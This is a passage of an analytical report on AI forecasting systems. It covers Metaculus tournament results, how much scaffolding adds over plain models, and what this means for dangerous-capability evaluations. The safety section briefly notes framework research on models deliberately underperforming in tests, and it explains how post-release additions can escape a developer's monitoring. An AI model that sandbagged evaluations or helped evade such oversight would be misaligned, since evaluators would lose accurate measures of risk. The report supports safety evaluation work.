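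Some of the lead may also come from the model's reasoning setting, which hardly counts as scaffolding. In *FutureEval Spring Results* (Wilson, 2026), Metaculus compared eight pairs of simple bots that differed only in how much reasoning the model did. The bot with more reasoning won in all eight. If the setting made no difference and the pairs were independent, that would happen only once in 256 times, but the pairs weren't fully independent because they all answered the same questions. Still, the eight pairs together are much better evidence that reasoning helps than the GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs alone. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.32 with high reasoning and 4.56 without it, a difference about as large as a typical lead of the elaborate bots in autumn. If any of those bots ran GPT-5 at a higher reasoning setting than the simple bot did, part of their lead came from that.

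### Nine months of model progress

Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. The simple bots improve by about 0.9 points a month as new models come out, so a lead of 5 to 11 points corresponds to 5.6 to 12.2 months, and the midpoint of 8 points to about nine months.

Other Metaculus figures fit this monthly rate. On its model leaderboard, the best simple bot is about 16 points behind the Pros, which is roughly the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. OpenAI released those two models 18 months apart, which again gives 0.9 points a month. If this rate held, the simple bots would overtake the Pros around June 2027.

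But progress has been much less regular than a monthly rate suggests. In the spring 2026 comparison of Metaculus' own bots, o3 scored 8.46 and GPT-5.2 with high reasoning scored 8.62. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 eight months after o3, so at 0.9 points a month it should have scored about 7 points higher. At half the assumed rate, the same 8-point lead from scaffolding would equal a year and a half of model progress.

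The conversion also assumes that a point means the same thing in both measurements, although peer scores depend on the opponents. It further assumes that scaffolding would help another model as much as it helped GPT-5. Metaculus partly rejects this second assumption, saying that the estimate applies "only on top of the right model".

ForecastBench allows a rough check of the nine-month figure, with different questions and a different scoring rule. According to Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute estimated in October 2025 that the best models were improving by 0.016 Brier points a year. The complete system built by Alur and colleagues improved on o3 alone by 0.0145 points on ForecastBench questions, or 11 months of progress at that rate. On their harder set of market questions, it improved by 0.0066 points, or five months. These gains come from backtests and are measured against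 o3 alone, so they should, if anything, be larger than gains over a simple bot with news. They still suggest that the nine-month figure is about right.

### When the simple bots fell behind

For the first year of the tournaments, elaborate systems had no obvious advantage. A simple bot finished in the top ten every season and won once.

| Tournament | Best simple bot | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | GPT-4o | 4th |
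| Fourth quarter of 2024 | o1-preview | 6th |
| First quarter of 2025 | o1 | 1st of 45 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | o3 | 2nd of 96 |
| Autumn 2025 | Plain single-prompt bot | 14th of 134 |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.1 with high reasoning | 18th of 173 |

Metaculus's plain bot design did not reach the top ten in autumn 2025, but its modified bot with agentic search came 10th.

The growing number of entrants explains only part of the best simple bot's fall in rank, so scaffolds may have suddenly become useful in the second half of 2025. The best simple bot finished about a tenth of the way down the field in both autumn and spring, so its fall from 14th to 18th doesn't show that it became weaker relative to the field. But the earlier fall from 2nd to 14th is much too large to be explained by the number of entrants, since the bot would have come 3rd if it had kept its relative position.

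A better explanation is that other developers started using equally good models. Wilson and Bash report that most entrants in early 2025 avoided o1 because of its cost. Metaculus' simple o1 bot could therefore win with a better model, even if the others had better scaffolds. By autumn, 34 of the 39 developers who answered Metaculus' survey used a frontier model, and the simple bots had lost this advantage. *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* likewise concludes that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone has a frontier model.

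If this explanation is right, a scaffolded bot should already have beaten a simple bot using the same model in early 2025. That seems to have happened, since a hobbyist's scaffolded GPT-4o bot finished 36 places above the simple GPT-4o bot that season. One pair of bots is weak evidence, but the difference in rank is very large.

*FutureEval Spring Results* gives another explanation, that models have become better at using scaffolds. This is plausible for agentic search, which requires a model to plan, read and change direction over many steps. But newer models also do some of a scaffold's work without being told to, and GPT-5.4 gained nothing from the written belief state in Murphy's experiment. The ranks can't separate better scaffolds from models that use them better. Testing the explanation would require running the same scaffold on an old model and a new one, alongside a simple bot on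 each.

### The simple bot in the open tournament

In spring 2026, the winner, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.90 points per question and the best simple bot averaged 11.32. These scores aren't directly comparable, because GreeneiBot2 was scored against the whole field and the simple bot only against Metaculus' other in-house bots. If the outside developers' bots were better on average than the in-house ones, the simple bot would have scored less than 11.32 against the whole field, and the gap would be larger than 7.6 points.

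The simple bot came 18th in the open tournament, so it scored fewer points in total than the 10th-place bot, which had 3,750. It answered about 295 questions, so it averaged less than 12.7 points per question. GreeneiBot2's average was more than 6 points higher.

The leading bots also had newer models, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of scaffolding alone. Metaculus kept each of its bots unchanged all season, while other developers could switch models at any time. Nine of the ten highest-ranked outside developers who answered the spring survey used GPT-5.4 in their final forecasts, whereas the best simple bot used GPT-5.1.

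How a bot enters numerical forecasts may also explain some of the gap. Numerical questions made up 31% of the spring questions, and several prize winners from autumn 2025 complained that Metaculus' template handled such questions poorly. Some developers had also found a way to gain points without forecasting any better. If a question about a count, such as aircraft deliveries, used a continuous scale, a bot could put all its probability on whole numbers and none in between. Metaculus calls the result a "porcupine distribution" and changes the question format when it notices the problem.

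### What the winning developers did differently

Metaculus surveys developers after each tournament and compares their answers with their bots' results. In autumn 2025, 29 prize winners and 10 other entrants replied. Metaculus reports several large differences:

| Practice | Groups compared | More successful group | Less successful group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research sources used | Winners and non-winners | 1.75 | 1.00 |
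| Model calls per question | Winners and non-winners | About 28 | 7 |
| Looking up similar resolved questions | Winners and non-winners | 34% | 0% |
| Calculating base rates rigorously | Top 15 and bottom half of winners | 40% | 7% |
| Cost per question | Top 15 and bottom half of winners | About $1.40 | $0.50 |

The number of research sources correlated with the total score at 0.42 across all 39 respondents. Among winners, calculating base rates correlated with the score at 0.38, somewhat lower than capping extreme forecasts did.

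Each of these practices might improve forecasts, but the survey can't show that they do. A developer who cares a lot about winning will probably buy a second news service, make more model calls, look up base rates and check the logs for bugs. All of these habits will then correlate with high scores, even if only the bug fixes improved the forecasts. The cost figures have the same problem. At $1.40 a question, a 300-question tournament costs about $420, which mostly shows that the top developers were willing to spend money on several things at once.

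The comparison between winners and others is particularly unreliable because Metaculus requires prize winners to answer the survey, while other entrants volunteer. The ten who volunteered may not have been typical of those who won nothing.

In its spring 2026 survey, Metaculus compared 33 features with bots' scores and found four with a p-value below 0.05. One or two would be expected to pass by chance if none of the features mattered, and none of the four remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The strongest correlation, also 0.42, was with using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast. The number of research sources, which had looked important in autumn, correlated only weakly with the score in spring.

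In autumn, development time barely correlated with score (0.08). Some of the top ten bots took less than 40 hours to build, and others took more than four months of full-time work. However, every respondent who spent at least 80 hours won a prize, and most non-winners spent very little time, so some engineering seems necessary, perhaps to make the bot reliable. In spring, hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots.

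An experiment would be more informative than another survey. A developer could enter two versions of a bot that differ in one part, as Metaculus does when it compares reasoning settings. Wilson and Bash said in 2025 that they hoped to test different kinds of scaffolding this way. After the spring tournament, bot makers often advised that simplicity beats complexity and that research quality is a bottleneck. *FutureEval Spring Results* warns that some of this advice is probably mistaken, since few developers can run controlled comparisons.

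### Complete systems against professional forecasters

The simple bots provide a baseline for measuring how much scaffolding has raised performance. To measure how far bots are from the best human forecasting, Metaculus has compared a team of bots with a team of Pros in six tournaments so far. The table gives the bots' average head-to-head score, where 0 would mean equal accuracy.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
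|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Roughly −6.5 to 6 |

(The summer interval is calculated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports.)

There may have been no real change over the year covered by the first four scores, which appear to decline but have intervals that all include −15. The improvement of 18.8 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 is much clearer, with an interval of about 9 points either way. The tournaments were about nine months apart, so newer models would account for about 8 points at Metaculus' rate of 0.9 a month. That leaves roughly 10 points for better scaffolds, luck and other changes. This calculation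 is very rough, because the monthly rate comes from single simple bots and the interval is so wide that newer models could explain nearly all of the improvement. But it fits with the simple bots dropping out of the top ten over the same period.

The bot team's deficit in spring was small partly because it beat the Pros on numerical questions. It scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice and +3.47 on numerical. Without the numerical questions, its average would have been about −2.8. Bots can enter a detailed probability curve through a program, while Pros have to draw theirs on a screen, which may explain part of the bots' lead on these questions. The lead may also be luck, since there were only 27 numerical questions.

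How close AI is to the Pros depends heavily on the bot. When Metaculus ranked bots and Pros together as individuals on the 99 questions they shared in spring, the average Pro scored 22.6 points per question. GreeneiBot2, the best complete system, scored 20.5, only about 2 points less. No simple bot made the top 20. The participant in 20th place had 1,205 points in total, so even the best simple bot must have averaged about 12 or less, at least 10 points behind the average Pro. GreeneiBot2 was the best of more than a hundred bots, so its score probably overstates its skill somewhat.

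Complete systems also seem to be about nine months ahead of simple bots, in line with Metaculus' estimate. If simple bots would overtake the Pros around June 2027, the best complete systems should do so around September 2026. In the summer 2026 tournament, four of the ten Pros finished above every bot, down from nine in spring, so at least one bot beat the other six Pros. Individual ranks are noisy, though, and the bot team's small improvement between the two seasons could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

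The Pros can use language models in their research, so they are not a purely human reference either. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo improved people's accuracy by 24–28%. The Pros may therefore also become more accurate as the models improve.

### The Metaculus Cup

Bots also compete with people in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions that is open to everyone. Here too, simple bots have done respectably and complete systems have done much better.

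In the summer 2025 Cup, Metaculus' simple bot using Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551, but most entrants answer few questions. It also came 37th among the 51 who answered more than three-quarters of them. In autumn it came 23rd of 42 by the same standard. In spring 2026, a simple bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 54.

An elaborate system from the forecasting company Preseen came third in that spring Cup, behind two people. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* concluded that people and AI systems were in "a statistical dead heat", given how much luck such a contest involves. The simple bot and Preseen's system faced the same questions that season, but they may have used different models, so we can't attribute all of the 30 places between them to scaffolding.

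An AI won the Cup for the first time on September 5, 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours working on it and a couple of thousand dollars on computing power and data. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. This agrees with the surveys, in which long development brought no clear advantage, though a single season's winner could easily have been lucky.

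The result is weaker evidence about human and AI ability than the comparison with the Pros. The Cup's human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world, and its questions resolve within about four months, so it doesn't test forecasts over several years. With only fifty questions, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 7 points per question, even if scores varied as little as in the spring Pro comparison. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares the recent Cups to exhibition matches. Even so, he changed his mind about AI forecasters. A year earlier, he had written that the best models couldn't compete with the best people.

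He attributes their improvement largely to the amount of research they can do. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents that Ethiopia's electoral board had published. A human forecaster could find someone to translate them, but would rarely do so for one question among fifty. A bare model couldn't have got those results, and the simple bot would have had them only if they were in its news summary.

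Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months of trading on the prediction market Kalshi. This was the sixth-best return in the market's history, so it is an extreme result selected from many attempts. FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth in the Cup, made a more ordinary 6% on a $100,000 portfolio between June and September.

### The claim of parity on ForecastBench

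In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute claimed that AI had likely reached parity with superforecasters. It based this claim on ForecastBench's Tournament board, which is open to complete systems, rather than its Baseline board of plain models.

The leading systems on the two boards may use different models, so the difference between their top scores can't be read as an elicitation gap. The boards still help readers decide what a claim about "AI" refers to. GPT-4.5, the best model Metaculus cites from the benchmark, scored 0.101 in October 2025, while the superforecasters scored 0.081. The institute's trend at the time, an improvement of 0.016 points a year, implied parity around November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The July claim came four months before that estimate, well within the interval.

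The claim's statistical support is modest. Dominus reports that the institute tested whether its leading systems were as accurate as the superforecasters and got p-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these differences is statistically significant, but a test with too little data can miss a real difference, so high p-values alone don't establish that two forecasters are equally good. The institute noted that many of the confidence intervals overlapped substantially, which fits parity better than a clear AI lead. Its word "likely" seems reasonable, as long as readers don't take parity to mean that AI has beaten the superforecasters.

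Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the choice of questions. The institute's examples of market questions were whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment argues that a forecaster can use sports databases and climate records for these, while its own clients ask about new geopolitical situations and risks for which there is little data.

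This is a good objection to applying the result to every kind of forecasting. A system with code and data tools has a large advantage on the temperature question because it can calculate how often a July that started this warm went on to break the record. Those tools would help much less in predicting whether a new military government will survive the year. But they do improve accuracy on questions like the temperature one, and many useful questions are of that kind.

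Good Judgment also complains that nobody has established whether the top systems forecast independently or mostly combine market prices. A system that depends on those prices will lose much of its accuracy on questions without an active market.

The existing human comparison relies on superforecasts from 2024, so a new comparison would settle more than further argument about the old one. In the round planned for autumn 2026, people and current systems could answer the same questions at the same time. To measure the elicitation gap as well, the institute would need to test the plain version of each system's model.

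### Do the gains from the parts add up?

A developer can estimate the accuracy of a complete system by adding the gains from separate studies only if each method helps as much when combined with the others as it does alone. Those gains might be, say, 0.02 from news, 0.007 from fine-tuning and 0.016 from recalibration.

A few of the backtests described earlier compare complete systems with the same models used simply. The table shows improvements in Brier score, so larger numbers are better. The first three rows come from Alur and colleagues. The last is for the Qwen3-32B model that Turtel and colleagues trained, tested on Metaculus questions.

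| Additions | Gain from each alone | Sum | Gain from both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic search; averaging ten runs | 0.0039; −0.0009 | 0.0030 | 0.0081 |
| Agentic search; market price | 0.031; 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.041 |
| Supervisor with search; final correction | 0.0015; 0.0064 | 0.0079 | 0.0064 |
| Fine-tuning; recalibration | 0.068; 0.047 | 0.115 | 0.079 |

Search and averaging each seem to improve accuracy more when used together. Averaging ten runs without search did no better than o3 alone, perhaps because the runs all lacked the same information. With search, each run can find different articles, and averaging combines what they found. However, the figures for single runs may come from slightly different prompts, and 498 forecasts are probably too few to establish differences of a few thousandths.

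Fine-tuning and recalibration overlap heavily because both improve badly calibrated probabilities, so applying one removes most of the error that the other would have removed. Both recalibration figures use corrections fitted with hindsight. The supervisor and the final correction may overlap for a similar reason, if the supervisor mainly made cautious forecasts more extreme.

The fine-tuning studies fit this pattern. Mantic's training raised accuracy more than twice as much when the model had research and a scenario tool as when it had neither, so training and these additions reinforced each other. For GLM-4.5-Air, the benefits of training and Murphy's scaffold probably overlap, because both can make up for poor searches.

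Additions that bring in new information will therefore probably make other parts more useful, while the gains from additions that correct the same fault will probably overlap. This also makes it hard to say how much of a system's accuracy comes from any one part. Recalibration seems to contribute only 0.011 points if a developer fine-tunes Qwen3-32B first, but 0.047 if the developer recalibrates first, although the finished system is the same.

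## What a bare-model score says about what a determined actor could obtain

A developer can measure how well a model forecasts on its own before releasing it, but can't know which search tools, scaffolds and data other people will add. This matters if accurate forecasts could help someone do serious harm.

### Why forecasting might be dangerous

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. One is "political strategy", the social modelling and planning needed to gain political influence when many other people are involved. The paper's example is a model that scores highly in forecasting competitions on global affairs or political negotiations.

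Shevlane and colleagues define extreme risks as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable political disruption, such as a war between states. A forecast can't cause any of this by itself, but many harmful plans depend on how other people will react. A government considering a blockade wants to know whether its rival would send warships. A trader planning to spread a false rumour wants to know how far the share price will fall before the company denies it. The paper's "deception" category includes predicting how a lie will affect a person, which is close to the skill the trader needs.

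They expect the riskiest cases to combine several capabilities, some of which the user or another AI system might supply. Forecasting is probably one of these capabilities, because it mostly helps people choose between plans they can already carry out.

Toby Shevlane, the paper's first author, later left Google DeepMind and is now chief executive of Mantic, according to *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds*. Accurate forecasts have many legitimate uses, so his move doesn't show that he has stopped worrying about the risk.

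### Do safety frameworks track forecasting?

None of the eight risk categories in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is forecasting or political strategy. OpenAI measures every major new model for the three "tracked" categories, which are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The five "research" categories cover risks that OpenAI is still studying, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests. The company deals with persuasion outside the framework, partly by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, as *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. The April 2025 framework may soon be replaced, because OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

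The omission is understandable because OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Forecasting accuracy is easy to measure, but it's hard to specify how better forecasts would lead to thousands of deaths, and most political harms develop slowly enough for others to respond.

It is less clear whether the risk is "net new". To qualify, the outcome must have been impossible with the tools of 2021, when superforecasters and prediction markets already existed. But OpenAI also considers who can achieve the outcome, at what scale and at what cost, so the risk might count if a small group can buy a thousand expert-level forecasts for the price of one.

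The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" among fourteen capabilities that could be sources of systemic risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code is voluntary guidance for developers on complying with the EU's AI Act.

However, forecasting isn't one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A developer has to consider forecasting when it looks for further risks, for example to democratic processes or economic security, but it may conclude that its model poses none. Forecasting could also come up in an assessment of manipulation, since somebody who can predict how voters will react can choose messages accordingly. The Code therefore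 gives evaluators a reason to consider forecasting but doesn't require them to test it.

### What an actor can add after release

A bare score may understate the risk because a developer tests the model once, perhaps with a plain prompt. After release, an actor can add everything described in the earlier sections, keep whatever works, and try again when a better tool appears.

| Addition | What the actor needs | How the developer of a closed model could interfere |
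|---|---|---|
| Better prompts, repeated runs | Ordinary access to the model | Monitor usage, although the requests look like normal questions |
| News search and a scaffold | A search subscription and some programming | The same; an outside search runs beyond the developer's view |
| Recalibration | A record of forecasts on resolved questions | Not at all, because this is arithmetic on the model's answers |
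| Fine-tuning | The model's weights or a training service | Refuse to offer training |
| Private data | The data | Monitor prompts, if the actor sends the data to the model |

With an open-weight model, the developer can't interfere with any of these after release.

Even a model's developer may not know what it can do. Shevlane and colleagues call this "capability overhang". Their example is GPT-3, which had been available for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance.

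Private data are the hardest addition for an evaluator to imitate. Hindustan Times reports that Mantic gives its system obscure paywalled datasets that models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can't easily reach. Preseen is trying to score the track records of news pundits so that its system can give more weight to the more accurate ones. Other actors could use data that are much harder to obtain, such as a political party's canvassing records, a bank's records of its clients' orders, or messages that an intelligence service has intercepted from the people whose behaviour it wants to predict.

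No public benchmark contains such data, but it would be a mistake to credit the model with everything they add. An analyst who reads intercepted messages will also forecast better. For judging risk, the relevant quantity is the model's contribution:

uplift = accuracy with the data and the best system built on the model − accuracy with the data and the actor's next best option.

The danger depends on how much more accurately a determined actor could forecast with the model than with their next best option, which might be a team of analysts, an older model or a market price. A bare-model score doesn't measure either accuracy. It can understate the danger because it is usually lower than what the actor could reach by adding retrieval, scaffolding, ensembling or fine-tuning. But a high score isn't necessarily alarming, because the next best option may be about as accurate.

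### What evaluators have to do about elicitation

The Code requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating a model, for example by adjusting its computing budget, scaffold and tools, or by fine-tuning it. Their elicitation must at least match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario they are assessing, and it must also match how they expect customers to use the model. Testing forecasting with a bare model would fall short of this standard, because almost anybody with a serious interest in the answers would add a news search.

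Evaluation teams also need enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks. That is about 160 hours for one person, slightly more than Jeffrey Liang spent on the bot that won the Metaculus Cup. A competent team could therefore build a comparable bot, at least for public questions, and could start from the scaffolds that hobbyists have published.

Shevlane and colleagues similarly recommend testing models both with and without additions such as external tools, and using prompts or fine-tuning to reveal hidden capabilities. They warn that publishing an elicitation method could help a bad actor if the method took creativity or long experimentation to find. This warning matters little in forecasting, because tournament entrants already routinely describe their methods and sometimes release their code.

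*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the framework as treating any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI plans to combine cheap, frequent tests with occasional "deep dives". A bare-model forecasting score would work as one of the frequent tests if somebody regularly checked it against a fully built system.

For Anthropic, the available evidence concerns its tests in other areas. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers, including Anthropic, had reported with the Code's elicitation requirements. The reported measures include flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in cyber tests, and scores in weapons knowledge tests that count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Five-attempt scoring wouldn't carry over to forecasting, because a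 forecaster with five different probabilities can't tell which is best until the question resolves, whereas a programmer can often check which of five attempts works.

The Code lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. But scores on such benchmarks can rank two models in the wrong order. In Murphy's experiment, GPT-5.4 scored about a point higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro without a written belief state and 2.4 points lower with one. Compared with GPT-5.4, Gemini would have looked similarly safe in the first test and clearly more capable in the second. The Code's other conditions, including a wide safety margin, are meant to catch such cases, but they only work if the developer knows that additions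 like a belief state help some models more than others.

### A worked safety margin

The Code also requires signatories to leave a safety margin for under-elicitation and for capability improvements after the test when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Metaculus' figures allow a rough estimate of both for forecasting. Scaffolding a model added 5 to 11 peer-score points to the score of its simple baseline bot in autumn 2025, and newer models add about 0.9 points a month.

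Suppose an evaluator tests the best available model in a simple bot and finds it 16 points behind the Pros, roughly where Metaculus puts the best simple bot. The next test is some months away.

| Months until the next test | Scaffold | Newer models | Total margin | Best system compared with the Pros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 to 11 | 0 | 5 to 11 | 11 to 5 points behind |
| 3 | 5 to 11 | 2.7 | 7.7 to 13.7 | 8.3 to 2.3 behind |
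| 6 | 5 to 11 | 5.4 | 10.4 to 16.4 | 5.6 behind to 0.4 ahead |
| 12 | 5 to 11 | 10.8 | 15.8 to 21.8 | 0.2 behind to 5.8 ahead |

With six months between tests, the midpoint of the margin is 13.4 points. If the simple bot typically gave the actual outcome a probability of 60%, a margin of that size would raise the probability to about 69%. If an evaluator set the danger line at Pro-level forecasting and read the plain score as 16 points short of it, someone might still reach that line before the next test.

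Astral Codex Ten made a similar estimate in July 2026 by adding nine months of progress to the trend for plain models. This put the best systems at about 31 points, compared with 36 for the Pros. Several people in the field told the blog's author that nine months was an underestimate by then.

The gain of 0.9 points a month comes from newer models replacing old ones, not from improvement in a released model. It belongs in the margin if the evaluator wants to know what an actor could get from the whole market. To estimate the risk from one particular model, the evaluator would instead need to know how quickly scaffolds for that model improve, and no good estimate of that exists. Leaving out later models altogether would understate that risk, though, because a model might use future models as tools, as Shevlane and colleagues point out.

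The figures in the table could also be too low. A tournament score is uncertain by about 4 points either way, so a cautious evaluator would add those 4 points too. A truly bare model would need a larger margin than a simple bot, but no live test has measured well how much larger. On the other hand, the scaffold figure is probably somewhat too high because of how Metaculus selected the elaborate bots.

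*Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that evaluators state such assumptions openly and defend them. When tests on current models are meant to give early warning about future ones, the assumptions include that elicitation is adequate and that testing is frequent enough to catch the warning signs. In this example, testing quarterly instead of yearly would reduce the margin by 8.1 points, more than the whole uncertainty about the scaffold.

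The danger line is the weakest part of the example, because pro forecasters already exist and nobody regards them as an extreme risk. A margin can show that a capability will arrive earlier than a plain score suggests, but the evaluator still has to explain what somebody could do with it.

### Forecasting for money

Trading offers some evidence of how much people get out of a model when they have a strong incentive to try. In the best-known case, the Preseen developer turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months.

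Pure luck is a poor explanation for this result, given that he was known to be running a forecasting system. His money grew about 55,000-fold, assuming he added none along the way. If every bet were at fair odds, no strategy could achieve that with a probability above 1 in 55,000, so a million gamblers who all tried would produce at most about 18 such fortunes on average. Most people don't gamble that aggressively, and fees make the odds worse than fair. But selection still matters, because newspapers don't report on developers who started with $35 and lost it.

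Skill doesn't need to have been spectacular, because small advantages compound. Suppose a market prices an event at *q* and the true chance is *p*. A bettor who always stakes the share of their money that makes it grow fastest (the Kelly rule) gains, in average logarithmic growth per bet,

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)].

A forecast of *p* also beats the market's expected log score by this amount. If *q* is 50% and *p* is 55%, the amount is 0.005. Growing money 55,000-fold takes a total of about 10.9, or roughly 2,200 such bets, about 70 a week over seven months. On Metaculus' scale, 0.005 is half a point per question. A tournament would need around 10,000 questions to detect an advantage that small, even with the lower spread of scores seen in spring 2026.

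In practice, the compounding can't continue. Under the Kelly rule, the bettor stakes 10% of their money each time, which is $100,000 once they have a million. According to Astral Codex Ten, a bettor who finds a mispriced market can often stake only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. With $3,000 stakes and the same five-point advantage, the expected profit is $300 per bet, so making $1.94 million takes about 6,500 bets, or more than 200 a week.

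An automated system can bet on hundreds of markets a week, which a person who needs several hours to research each one couldn't do. Speed is therefore probably a large part of the explanation, and forecasting scores don't measure it. A bare model is just as fast, but without news it couldn't identify which prices were wrong.

The developer told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat the feat. His system had taken the limited easy money on Kalshi, and other people with similar systems had started to compete for the rest. His return partly reflects how inefficient the market was when he started trading.

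FutureSearch's 6% gain on Kalshi over the summer looks more typical, and could easily be due to either skill or luck. The company also claims to have beaten the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises or falls. Its chief executive, Dan Schwarz, claims in *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI forecasting is now superhuman. FutureSearch sells forecasts, so both claims need independent confirmation.

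Results in one contest don't reliably carry over to the next. Preseen's system came third in the spring Metaculus Cup but was 40th at one point in the summer. It beat every human in Metaculus' Market Pulse competition, which covers only finance. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI may have a particular advantage in finance because the data are plentiful and well organised.

None of these traders ran a plain version of the same model alongside their system, so their profits don't measure the elicitation gap. The profits do show that determined people have built systems good enough to make money from public questions, though this falls short of manipulating a market or winning a war.

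### Actors could already buy good forecasts

Governments and large companies have been able to hire superforecasters for years, and anybody can read a market price. If a dangerous actor can already get an expert forecast, a model of similar accuracy seems to add little.

For a single important question, this is largely right. But a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. When Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's system whether US respiratory infections would halve by 2040, it consulted 212 sources in five minutes and gave a probability of 7%, for $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Agreement on one question doesn't show that any of these forecasts is right, since the two systems may have read the same sources.

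Low cost matters most to an actor comparing many plans. A thousand forecasts would cost about $8,000 at that price, compared with more than $10 million for human teams. Secrecy matters too, because an actor who hires a panel of forecasters has to tell them the plan. Using a commercial model also reveals something to the company that runs it, whereas running an open-weight model locally reveals nothing beyond its web searches.

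Market prices are harder to beat, as tests by Alur and colleagues showed. But markets mostly cover questions of general interest, and there is no market price for how a particular minister would respond to a particular threat.

The extra risk is therefore small for actors with large budgets and staffs, and greater for small groups that couldn't afford good forecasts before, though small groups have less power to act on what they learn.

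### Secret plans are unlike tournament questions

Most of the evidence for large elicitation gains comes from public questions that resolve within months. A secret plan might concern events several years away and have no similar cases. News search adds a lot to a forecast of next month's election, but it can't find articles about a plan nobody has announced. The 5 to 11 points from scaffolding may therefore overstate what an actor would gain on the questions most relevant to harm.

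Little evidence exists about the accuracy of forecasts several years ahead, because researchers would have to wait years for the answers. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment still has an edge at that range, although AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI and got 1% and 2.2%. Its author, who favours such a treaty, decided the question was probably outside the range where the systems could be trusted. He half admits that this may be an excuse, but no track record exists to settle the matter. Someone who asked an AI system for a long-range forecast about a secret plan would also have no track record to show whether to trust the answer.

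Valuable questions also tend to take more work. *The near term potential of AI forecasting for public* argues that answering them takes something closer to a research project than the few hours of work behind most public forecasts. *Telling the Future* adds that a single probability is hard to act on, because decision makers need to know why something is likely and what would change that probability.

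These points weaken the argument in its general form, but they don't make a bare score safer to rely on. If tournament questions are unlike the dangerous ones, a bare model's tournament score is also a poor guide to its ability on the dangerous ones. Speed and persistence also help most in long research projects. Telling the Future says that a model can do in half an hour research that would take its author a week.

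### Conditional forecasts

Anticipating an opponent requires a conditional forecast, the probability of one event if another happens. For example, a government planning a blockade wants to know how likely its rival is to send warships if the blockade goes ahead.

In about 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand the conditional questions. Researchers at the institute expect gradual improvement, but think AI still does worse on conditional questions than the top superforecasters. They are working on a better measurement.

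A correct conditional forecast can still mislead a planner. Blockades usually happen when relations are already bad, so warships are more likely when one occurs, even if the blockade itself makes no difference. The planner needs the causal effect, but real history can't be rerun to measure it. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

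For an actor who wants to outmanoeuvre an opponent, this is a serious limitation, and it counts against the claim that tournament results already demonstrate a capability for political strategy. It matters much less for trading, which mostly needs ordinary forecasts. The test is also old for this field. Bots have since largely caught up with the Pros on ordinary questions, so evaluators shouldn't assume that the 2025 weakness remains.

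A scaffold might help here as well. A program could prompt a model for a separate forecast for each combination of conditions, such as good or bad relations with or without the blockade, and then combine the forecasts. Ten two-valued variables would require 1,024 forecasts, which would be too many for a human team but only expensive for a program. It is unknown whether the combined forecast would be accurate.

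### How predictable the world is

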